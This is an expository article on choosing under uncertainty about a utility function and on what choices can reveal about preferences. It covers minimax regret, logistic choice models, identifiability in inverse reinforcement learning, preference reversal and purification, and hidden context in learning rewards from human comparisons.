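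When hypotheses differ only in how they evaluate risk, a common scale is comparatively easy to find. Harris suggests that all reasonable ways of evaluating risk agree about options whose results are certain. We can then measure each risky option under each hypothesis by the certain outcome that is equally good under that hypothesis.

### Choosing without an average

If none of these scales is convincing, the doctor could act on the most probable hypothesis and ignore the rest. Only one utility function then ranks the treatments, so its unit does not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the choice depends on how finely we divide the hypotheses. Suppose the doctor is 60% confident that partial recovery is worth about 0.9 to the patient and 40% confident that it is worth 0.4. The doctor chooses medication. If we split the first hypothesis into 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92,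 with a probability of 20% each, 0.4 becomes the most probable value and the doctor operates. The rule also ignores a hypothesis that is 49% likely, even if the chosen treatment would be disastrous under it.

A more cautious rule is to prefer one option to another only if it has at least as high an expected utility under every candidate, and a higher one under some. This needs neither a common scale nor probabilities for the candidates, because every comparison is within a single candidate. By this rule, the doctor should reject the inferior drug, which is worse than medication under both hypotheses. But the rule does not rank medication against surgery, so a person or machine that follows it has incomplete preferences.

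The rule is more informative when there are more options. The milder operation from the previous section is worth 0.86 under the first hypothesis and 0.66 under the second. Tossing a coin between medication and surgery is worth 0.8 and 0.55, so the doctor should never do that if the milder operation is available. The rule still does not determine which of the three treatments the doctor should choose.

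Minimax regret always gives an answer, apart from ties. The regret of an option under a candidate is how far its expected utility falls short of the best available, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_A\max_j\Big[\max_B EU_j(B)-EU_j(A)\Big]$$

Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, apply minimax regret to automated decision aids. People's utility functions are often too large and complex for a program to learn in full, so it has to make recommendations while many candidate utility functions remain possible.

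If medication and surgery are the only options, medication has a regret of 0 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 under the second. Surgery has a regret of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 under the first and 0 under the second. Surgery's largest regret is smaller, so the doctor should operate. But if we double the utilities under the first hypothesis, surgery's regret rises to 0.4 and medication becomes the better choice. The choice switches at a factor of 1.5, as it did when we averaged two equally likely hypotheses. So minimax regret needs a common unit of utility, even though it doesn't need probabilities. Programs like those that *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* describes set this unit by fixing the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 before they calculate regrets.

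Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, requires more comparability between the hypotheses than averages or regrets do. On the original scale it favours surgery, with a minimum of 0.7 against 0.4 for medication. If we add 0.5 to every utility under the second hypothesis, the minimum for medication rises to 0.9 while the minimum for surgery stays at 0.7, so maximin favours medication instead. Adding a constant in this way does not affect regrets or the ranking by averages.

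| Rule | Needs probabilities for the candidates | Needs a common unit | Needs a common zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average (standard form) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most probable candidate | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement of all candidates | No | No | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | No |
| Maximin | No | Yes | Yes |

A doctor who cannot settle on a scale can still check how much the choice of treatment depends on it. With all three treatments available and equal probabilities, the milder operation has a higher average than surgery if $k$ is above 0.25, and than medication if $k$ is below 6.5. By minimax regret, it is the best choice for any $k$ between 0.2 and 7.5. Both ranges include the original scale, the doubled one, and the factor of 6 for a doctor whose only doubt is how much the patient dreads death, so the doctor can choose the milder operation without deciding which of these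 scales is right.

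## What can choices reveal about a utility function?

So far we have given the doctor two candidate values for partial recovery, 0.9 and 0.4. A real doctor would have to estimate such values from what people say and do. Researchers ask people about their utilities, fit statistical models to their choices, or infer their goals from long stretches of behaviour. All these methods need a choice model, an assumption linking utilities to what we observe, including how often people make mistakes and what kind. A utility function is identifiable if, given the assumptions made, unlimited data of the kind considered would determine it uniquely.

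### Asking people directly

The most direct method is to ask people questions like the one the traveller answered about Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Health researchers call this the standard gamble, and it is slow. In decisions about prenatal testing, an outcome combines the test a woman has, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether she loses the pregnancy, what she learns about the fetus and whether she can have another pregnancy. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, count 108 combinations, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers get through about ten an hour, and people contradict themselves much more often after the first few questions.

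Chajewska and Koller therefore use other people's answers to help interpret each person's own. They assume that the population consists of several types of people. Everybody of type $t$ has a list of numbers $w$, drawn from a normal distribution for that type, and these numbers generate a utility for every outcome. The utilities that a person reports are

$$u=A_t\,w+\varepsilon$$

where $A_t$ is a table of how the numbers combine and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that averages zero. One number might represent the contribution of a later pregnancy, whatever else happens. Since there are usually fewer numbers in $w$ than outcomes, a woman can answer fewer questions, and the model fills in the rest.

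The best estimate of $w$ is a compromise between the person's answers and the average for her type. With a single number, an answer $u$, a type average $\mu$, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a variance of $s^2$ among people of the type, it is

$$\hat w=\frac{u/\sigma^2+\mu/s^2}{1/\sigma^2+1/s^2}$$

Suppose our patient had once told an interviewer that partial recovery was worth 0.9 to him, while people of his type average 0.4. If the two variances are equal, the estimate is 0.65, and the doctor should operate. This estimate is better than his own answer if he misunderstood the question, but a serious mistake if he meant what he said. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking more questions when someone's answers are atypical.

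Chajewska and Koller tested the model on interviews from a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Of 70 women, 51 completed the whole interview, in which they assessed 22 outcomes by the standard gamble and again on a visual analogue scale, where a person marks how good each outcome is on a line. Chajewska and Koller tried models with one, two and three types of women, and three types fitted both sets of answers best. Models in which the types combined an outcome's features in different ways did better than models in which all types combined them in the same way.

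They warn that the sample is too small to show the true structure of the women's utilities, and their tests on artificial data support the warning. Given 10 to 100 samples of answers generated from two types of people, the program always found the same pair of structures, whichever structures had produced the data. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 samples to get them right or nearly right.

A larger sample would not fix every problem. The standard gamble and the visual analogue scale are known to give very different utilities, so Chajewska and Koller analysed them separately. Noise that averages zero cannot explain this difference, because two methods measuring the same utilities with such noise would agree on average. Nor can it explain why people who have experienced an outcome tend to rate it higher than people who only imagine it. The model assumes that an underlying $w$ exists, so a good fit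 does not show that anything in the women's minds corresponds to it.

### Choices that vary

People also choose differently on different occasions when nothing relevant seems to have changed. As *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) points out, no single utility function can then fit all their answers if we assume that they always pick the better option. Random utility models allow for this by treating the utilities as partly random. The most common version gives the probability of choosing A over B by the logistic formula:

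$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures consistency. At $\lambda=0$ the person chooses either option with equal probability, and as $\lambda$ grows she chooses the one with the higher utility more reliably.

Suppose a commuter takes the train on 73% of mornings and the bus on the rest. We can rearrange the formula to get

$$\lambda\,(u(\text{train})-u(\text{bus}))=\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1$$

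We can infer from the data that the difference in utility multiplied by her consistency is about 1, but we can't infer either factor separately. The difference in utility could be 0.1 with a consistency of 10, or 2 with a consistency of 0.5. If she also chooses the bus over walking on 88% of mornings when those are her only options, the product for that pair is about 2. So if she is equally consistent in both choices, the difference in utility between the bus and walking is twice the difference between the train and the bus. The model also predicts that she would choose the train over walking about 95% of the time, which we could check.

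With gambles we can learn more. Let the patient answer many hypothetical questions about his treatment, with death at 0 and full recovery at 1. He prefers medication to surgery 73% of the time when surgery has a 70% chance of success, and 62% of the time when it has an 80% chance. If partial recovery is worth $m$, the formula requires

$$\lambda(m-0.7)\approx 1,\qquad \lambda(m-0.8)\approx 0.5$$

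so $\lambda$ is 5 and $m$ is 0.9. But 5 is his consistency per unit of the difference between death and full recovery. Another patient might score 10 because he cares twice as much about that difference or because he answers twice as carefully. Choice frequencies therefore do not supply the common scale that we needed for averaging rival utility functions.

Developers of language models often learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of answers and use it as a utility function in training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares two improvements to an answer: fixing an obvious spelling mistake, and replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the logistic formula gives the two improvements about the same value. People are consistent about the spelling mistake because it is easy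 to see, even though it hardly matters. Most datasets also contain just one judgement about each pair of answers, so developers cannot directly observe how often people choose each answer.

### Random chooser or ignorant analyst?

The randomness in these models has more than one interpretation. In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone attributed it to the chooser, whose impression of each option fluctuates. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, took choice probabilities as basic and derived a logistic-type formula from an axiom about them. The economists Daniel McFadden and Charles Manski placed the uncertainty with the analyst. On their account, the commuter may choose the best option every morning, but the analyst cannot see all the reasons for the choice, such as a friend who sometimes takes the bus.

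Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the economists' account with one from machine learning, in which the agent likes varying its choices for its own sake. The accounts lead to the same formulas, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, with suitable settings, we cannot tell them apart by observing behaviour. Rawat and Rust doubt that the machine-learning account describes people, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own choices are. They mention that one could instead interpret the apparent taste for randomness as reflecting the effort of gathering information.

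The interpretation can reverse the advice we give. Suppose the city is thinking of cancelling the commuter's bus. Let her consistency be 1, so that the train is worth 1 on average and the bus 0. If she has hidden reasons for each choice, the better option on a given morning is worth more than the train's average, because she takes the bus when it suits her. Under the assumptions that produce the logistic formula, the average value of having both options is

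$$\ln(e^1+e^0)\approx 1.31$$

Cancelling the bus reduces this to 1, so she loses 0.31. But if she takes the bus only by mistake, having both options is worth 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73, and she gains 0.27 when the bus is cancelled. Her record of journeys is the same in both cases.

Variation between people can look like variation within one person. Suppose half of a group ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each option then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The same is true in a second group where half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. We therefore cannot distinguish the two groups by their pairwise choices, even though everyone in the second group ranks A in the middle and no one in the first does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot in general reveal how preferences vary among people,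 and that rankings of at least three options are necessary.

Pooling different people's preferences can even produce choices that no single utility or reward function fits. If equal numbers of people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A utility function u that fit these majorities would need u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) all to be positive, but the three differences add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this argument to show that no reward function fits some pooled preferences, however flexible the model that learns it.

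### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from how a person or machine behaves over time. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent's utility for a whole course of events is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, scenery and other factors. Its recommendations improved by 16–24% on a measure of route quality.

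Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the function that assigns 0 to everything, because every policy then has a total reward of 0 and they all tie for best. For example, a traveller who avoids busy roads could hate traffic, but could also care about nothing and have taken that route anyway.

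As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell treated the choice among these functions as an optimisation problem, looking for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero function, but only because the analyst has added a rule to the evidence from choices. Someone who slightly prefers one route and someone who strongly prefers it may both take it every day, so their choices alone don't reveal how strong the preference is.

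Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can learn from behaviour that may not be. They define a planner as whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy.

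More observations would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation. All the combinations that fit this policy make the same predictions, so which one is correct doesn't matter for predicting the person, though it may matter a great deal for helping her.

The patient's refusal of surgery, for instance, fits at least three explanations:

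| Explanation | Utilities (death, partial recovery, full recovery) | How he chooses | Best treatment for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pursuit | 0, 0.9, 1 | Highest expected utility | Medication |
| Perverse pursuit of the opposite | 0, −0.9, −1 | Lowest expected utility | None, so that he dies |
| Habit | Any | Always refuses operations | Unknown |

With the opposite utilities, surgery has an expected utility of −0.7 and medication −0.9. A man with these utilities who always chose what was worst for him would choose medication, just like the sensible man. The two men would make the same choice in every case, because reversing the signs of the utilities and then choosing the lowest expected utility instead of the highest selects the same option.

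### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because its program needs only two extra minus signs.

A planner and a reward function together determine the policy, so a program that describes both needs only a short addition to produce the policy. Hence no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd explanations are hardly more complicated than the policy, which makes them among the simplest. In one, the patient wants nothing and simply follows the policy. In another, he gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, so he never makes a mistake. A third reverses both the reward and the planner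 of the second, so he always chooses the action with the lowest reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that explanations people would find reasonable are more complicated, since they must specify every bias and its size. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. But even if the conjecture is false, we cannot use simplicity to choose between a reasonable explanation and its reversal.

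People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and that they could not have learned these from observing behaviour alone. Interpreting the patient's words also requires such assumptions, because speaking is behaviour too, and a perverse man who wanted to die might insist that he wanted to live.

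The theorem does not undermine Gul and Pesendorfer's view, because they read utilities as a record of choices, which rules out other planners. Everyone else can easily dismiss the perverse explanation using assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute. It is much harder to decide whether partial recovery is worth 0.9 to the patient, or whether it is worth 0.4 and fear of the operation distorts his choice, and sensible doctors may disagree.

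### What remains hidden if the choice model is right

Suppose we know that the logistic formula correctly describes the person's errors, with a consistency of 1, and we also know her beliefs and how much she discounts the future. Her choices then reveal the difference in total value between any two actions in the same situation, including the value of what follows each action, but not how good one situation is compared with another. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) finds the same limit for programs that learn from demonstrations. They can rank actions within a situation exactly, but comparisons between situations remain ambiguous.

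To see why, consider a woman who each day either stays at home or walks to a library and reads. Two reward functions explain her behaviour equally well:

| Action | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the library | −1 | 4 |
| Read there | 3 | −2 |

We obtained the second function from the first by adding 5 to the reward for arriving at the library and subtracting 5 from the reward for what she does there. She dislikes the walk and enjoys reading under the first function, but enjoys the walk and puts up with reading under the second. Under both functions, going to the library is worth 2 more than staying at home, so both predict that she will go on 88% of days.

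In general, let $h(s)$ be any number we like for each situation $s$. We can replace the reward $r(s,a)$ for action $a$ with

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,E[h(s')]-h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $E$ takes the average over where the action may lead, and $\beta$ is the discount factor (1 in the library example). The choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* attributes to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) the proof that, under these assumptions, two reward functions predict the same choices only if they differ in this way.

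The difference matters if the environment changes. Suppose a bridge closes, so that the walk only takes the woman back home. Under the first function, she would now set out on 27% of days, because walking is worth −1 and staying is worth 0. Under the second, she would set out on 98% of days. We could therefore tell which function is right by observing how often she sets out after the bridge closes. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function up to a constant.

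Economists who cannot run such an experiment often assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation. If we set staying at home at 0 and reading at 3, we infer −1 for the walk. If we wrongly set reading at −2, we infer 4. The anchor does not limit which patterns of choice the model can fit, and in that sense the *Lecture Note* is right to call it a normalisation and not a restriction. But with the wrong anchor, the model can fit past choices perfectly and still fail to predict what happens when the bridge closes, which is why Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". An anchor needs independent support if we want to use the result in a new environment.

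We also had to assume that we knew her beliefs. If she wrongly thinks the library has closed, we can't tell from her staying at home how much she likes reading. Researchers who know the rewards can instead use choices to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and used where they aimed their serves to estimate what they believed about their chances. If both beliefs and rewards are unknown, we face the same difficulty as with the farmer and the drought.

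In games, each player's choice also depends on what the others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another's strategy with logistic errors. If she has four possible actions, her response to a single strategy reveals only three differences in reward, which is not enough to determine four or more unknown weights. The paper's goal is therefore to find a reward function that approximately preserves the players' behaviour, whether or not it is the original.

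### When the choice model is wrong

Even a small error in the choice model can distort the estimated utilities. Suppose partial recovery is worth 0.9 to the patient and his consistency is 10. Asked to choose between certain outcomes, he would prefer full to partial recovery 73% of the time and partial recovery to death almost always. But he misreads one question in ten and answers it at random. The two rates become about 71% and 95%. If we apply the logistic formula without allowing for misreading, the products of consistency and utility difference come out at about 0.89 and 2.94, instead of 1 and 9. Partial recovery then appears to be worth

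$$\frac{2.94}{0.89+2.94}\approx 0.77$$

and an operation with an 80% chance of full recovery wrongly looks better than medication. We could detect the problem by asking him to choose between full recovery and death. The fitted model predicts that he will choose full recovery 98% of the time, but he does so only 95% of the time.

Some errors matter less. If we think the commuter is twice as consistent as she is, the estimated differences between her options are all half as large as they should be, but their order and ratios are still correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for behaviour over time. If an agent chooses each action with a logistic probability based on the action's value, a wrong estimate of the agent's consistency does not change the ranking of policies. By contrast, *Misspecification in Inverse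 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the assumption of perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification.

Despite these results, the logistic model is not safe to use in general. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the choice model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. The logistic model tolerates certain kinds of error, but an analyst who does not know how people err cannot be sure that people's errors are of those kinds.

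Systematic errors are a particular danger. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a short-sighted person who moves through a grid and heads for a small nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further off. A program that assumes she is merely inconsistent infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the other, or better. Similarly, a patient who thinks only about the painful first month after surgery may refuse it, and a doctor who overlooks this will overestimate how much the patient values partial recovery. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the estimates far more than the irrationality itself did. Some biases even made a person's goals easier to infer, as long as the program knew about them.

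An analyst may not be able to tell from the calculation that the choice model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward function, which need not be the agent's own. More data will then make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

### When several functions recommend the same act

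We can sometimes make a decision without knowing which candidate utility function is right. Suppose the patient's answers show only that partial recovery is worth between 0.75 and 0.95 to him. If the doctor must choose between medication and the original surgery, which is worth 0.7, medication is better throughout this range, so asking him more questions would not change the choice.

This depends on the options. The milder operation, with a 50% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of partial recovery, has an expected utility of 0.80 if the utility of partial recovery is 0.75, and 0.88 if it is 0.95. If this operation is available, it is better than medication at one end of that range and worse at the other, so the doctor's ignorance matters again.

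*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how much loss such ignorance can cause. The method keeps every reward function that fits the data, defines a loss that depends on how the answer will be used, and chooses the answer that minimises the largest loss across those functions. For the doctor's choice, this is the minimax regret rule. The doctor can lose at most 0.05 by choosing medication, which happens if partial recovery is worth 0.75, and at most 0.07 by choosing the milder operation, which happens if partial recovery is worth 0.95. Medication is therefore the safer choice, and a doctor who considers a loss of 0.05 too large needs more evidence. Lazzati and Metelli criticise the usual practice of picking any function that fits and acting as if it were correct, because it doesn't guarantee a limit on the loss.

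They also point out that if we must report a single reward function, the one with the smallest worst-case error may be one that the data rule out. For example, if we know that partial recovery is worth either 0.9 or 0.4, an estimate of 0.65 minimizes the worst-case error, at 0.25, even though we know it is wrong.

The same approach works for prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation, given the different ways it could represent the world that are consistent with its past behaviour. If all these representations lead to the same action, we can predict it without knowing which one the system has. In the library example, we can use either reward function to predict what the woman will do as long as the bridge is open.

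But we can check whether the remaining functions agree only after deciding which ones remain. We got the range from 0.75 to 0.95 by assuming that the patient's answers reflect what he wants. If we also allowed the perverse explanation, letting him die would have the highest expected utility under one of the remaining functions, and no evidence about his behaviour could rule out that function.

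## Does an inferred utility function describe anything beyond the data?

In an online discussion of inverse reinforcement learning, one participant argued that being uncertain about a utility function means believing that one candidate function is correct and continuing to update the probability of each. If several functions fit the data equally well, the participant added, even an agent that updates perfectly will never know for certain which is correct. Another participant agreed but asked why anyone would need to be certain about the function once they were certain about the policy.

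Two reward functions predict the same behaviour for the woman who walks to the library until the bridge closes, and very different behaviour afterwards, so we may be certain of her policy only while her circumstances stay the same. A correct utility function would therefore be useful, but this doesn't show that one exists. An agent that assigns probabilities to candidate utility functions assumes that one of them is correct, and it could do the same calculations even if none of them were.

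### Measurement, summary or pattern

Suppose an analyst studies the patient's answers and reports that partial recovery has a utility of 0.9 for him. The analyst may be claiming to have measured a utility function that the patient had before anyone questioned him and that helped to produce his answers. On this view, the estimate is correct only if its ratios of utility differences match those of the patient's function, so it could fit every answer and still be wrong.

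Alternatively, the figure may only summarise his choices. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the classic defence of this view in 1948. They compared people choosing among risks to an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots well by assuming that he calculates the paths of the balls, though nobody believes that he does. Friedman and Savage held that people likewise choose as if they calculated expected utilities, and that the test of this hypothesis is whether it predicts their choices. On this view, a utility function can fail the test, but if two functions predict equally well, neither is more correct.

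An inferred utility function may also describe something beyond the data, but only within a particular setting. The patient may reliably choose as if partial recovery were worth 0.9 when he reads consent forms and 0.4 when he talks to his family. Each figure would then describe a stable pattern and help us predict what he does in that setting, but neither would be his utility for partial recovery in general.

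These views differ on what should happen when we measure the same person's utilities in two ways. If a single utility function lies behind all his answers, the two results should agree, apart from errors that we can explain. If his answers follow only limited patterns, the results may differ consistently.

### Choices and prices that disagree

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets, each with a safe bet that had a high chance of a small prize and a long shot that had a low chance of a larger one. In a pair from a later experiment, the safe bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. The expected winnings are almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named the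 lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Suppose one of them prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If she is indifferent between each bet and its price, she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, finds the long shot as good as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and finds $3.50 as good as the safe bet. Her preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

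The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from careless experiments or weak incentives. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they paid one group a fixed sum and let another play one of its decisions for real money. To encourage honest prices, they drew an offer at random, and a participant sold her bet for that amount if it was at least as high as her price and otherwise played the bet. People who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time in the group with fixed pay and 70% of the time in the group playing for real money. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was much rarer in both groups.

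Collins and James (2015) note that preference reversal persisted through all of Grether and Plott's variations, but that James Cox and Grether later reduced it. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both inside and outside markets. In some experiments of this kind, the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as we would expect from random mistakes. The improvement fits two accounts. A defender of measurement can say that practice helped people express values they had all along, but people who had no settled price for a bet might also arrive at one by trading it repeatedly.

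It is also uncertain which axiom the participants violated. The random offer turns the pricing question into a gamble, and someone whose preferences violate independence may have reason to name a price other than the one at which she is indifferent. Her preferences might therefore still be transitive. Even then, she would not be maximising expected utility, which requires independence as well as transitivity.

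Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. Someone pricing a bet may start from the largest prize and adjust downwards too little, which favours the long shot. When she chooses between bets, she gives more weight to the chance of winning. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited *The Construction of Preference*, a collection of research on this idea.

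Constructed preferences can still look consistent. In the experiment where people first thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, those with high digits offered more for the goods, yet nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. An analyst who saw only one person's prices would find them sensible and could fit a utility function to them. But that person would have named different prices if her digits had been different, so her consistent answers do not show that she had those values beforehand.

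The experiments show that a figure may depend on the method used to obtain it, even when participants understand the question and have money at stake. They don't show that people have no values, since hardly anyone would pay more for a one-in-three chance of $4 than for a one-in-three chance of $16.

### Correcting choices to recover "true" preferences

Many economists treat such inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this practice, which Hausman named preference purification. One of their examples is an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then decided whether to sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the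 median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. The usual explanation is that giving up a mug feels worse than failing to gain one. Even if we agree that this is a bad reason to value a mug twice as highly, we still don't know which figure is the mistake.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) discuss a case much like our doctor's, in which a physician has to treat an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey violate expected utility theory. They propose fitting a model that includes common biases, then removing the biases to obtain a utility function. Suppose the patient said that partial recovery was as good to him as a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of death. Taken at face value, this answer gives partial recovery a utility of 0.9. But suppose his other answers suggest that he gives a 90% chance only as much weight as an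 unbiased person would give a 65% chance. The corrected utility is then 0.65, and the doctor should operate, because surgery has an expected utility of 0.7. Yet the patient would refuse this operation if he woke up, because the same bias would affect his decision.

The correction therefore needs a strong justification. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute the inconsistencies to instruments that measure the client's values imperfectly. On that assumption, 0.65 is a better measurement than 0.9. But if the patient's only values include his caution about probabilities, 0.65 describes a hypothetical person instead of him.

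Infante and colleagues object that purification presupposes an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Psychologists have studied the mechanisms that supposedly form the shell, but economists have not explained how the inner agent arrives at its preferences. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called SuperReasoner to show why good reasoning would not be enough. He has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all published information, but is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary man. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take cream cake if it is prominently displayed. SuperReasoner's choice may also depend on where the cake is, because seeing it may make him want it more, and this need not involve any error in reasoning that his other abilities could correct.

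They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has presumably misunderstood the prices. We can rank these options by cost without knowing the customer's psychology, but we have no such independent ranking of mugs and money, or of partial recovery and a risk of death.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a more cautious form of purification. They discard choices that a person made when her attention or reasoning was impaired, and rank two options only if her remaining choices agree. This method doesn't require her to have a complete set of hidden preferences, but it may leave the most important comparisons unresolved. For instance, if neither way of asking about the mug impaired the students' attention or reasoning, the method does not determine whether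 a student is better off with a mug or $5.

Hausman replied to the objection, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, conceded that he did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Hausman regards preferences only as evidence of what is good for people, and denies that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. He can therefore disregard a choice made in panic as poor evidence, whether or not a coherent set of preferences lies behind it. But if we disregard the choice for that reason, the corrected utility function is an estimate of what is good for the patient, and we have to defend it as such.

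*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purification relies on structural rationality, an economist can treat coherence as a standard for the person's preferences to meet, without claiming that some part of her mind already meets it.

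This answers the psychological objection but weakens the claim to have measured something. A person can usually make her preferences coherent in more than one way. Someone who makes the typical choices in Allais's problem could become consistent by changing either of them. A student could settle on $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between. Unless the person's own attitudes favour one of these changes, the inferred utility function partly reflects the economist's choice among them.

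### An estimate that describes nobody

The problem is clearer when the choices come from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a company that trains a chatbot to advise students about college by asking users which answers they prefer. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are from richer families and prefer other answers. The company does not record income, so the chatbot learns that users do not want this information.

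Suppose that 80% of students are rich and prefer an answer without the grant by 1 unit, while 20% are poor and prefer an answer with it by 20 units on the same scale. Mentioning the grant is then better on average by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units. But the company sees only that 80% of choices go against the grant, which the logistic formula converts into a utility difference of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in favour of leaving it out. No student has this preference, and the difference would fall to 0 if half of the students were poor, even if the preferences within each group stayed the same.

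A better formula could not recover the average from these choices either. If the poor students' preference were only 2 units, leaving the grant out would be better on average by 0.4, and the company would see the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by their average utility when an unrecorded factor, which they call hidden context, affects the choices.

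They also show that if every pair of options appears equally often, the usual method instead fits a function that ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. This ranking can depend on options that should be irrelevant. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. When the data contain only A and B, the fitted function puts A first, because A wins 60% of the comparisons. Once we add C, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B now has the higher fitted utility, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

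Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted function still ranks the options by average utility if the unrecorded factors add the same kind of independent noise to every option. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because income affects the value of that answer much more than the value of the others.

The same difficulty can arise with a single person. If the diner's mood affects her choices and we do not record it, a function fitted to all her dinners may match neither her choices on hungry evenings nor those on other evenings. We could call this function her average utility function only if her moods met the conditions above, or if we had other evidence of how strongly she felt in each mood.

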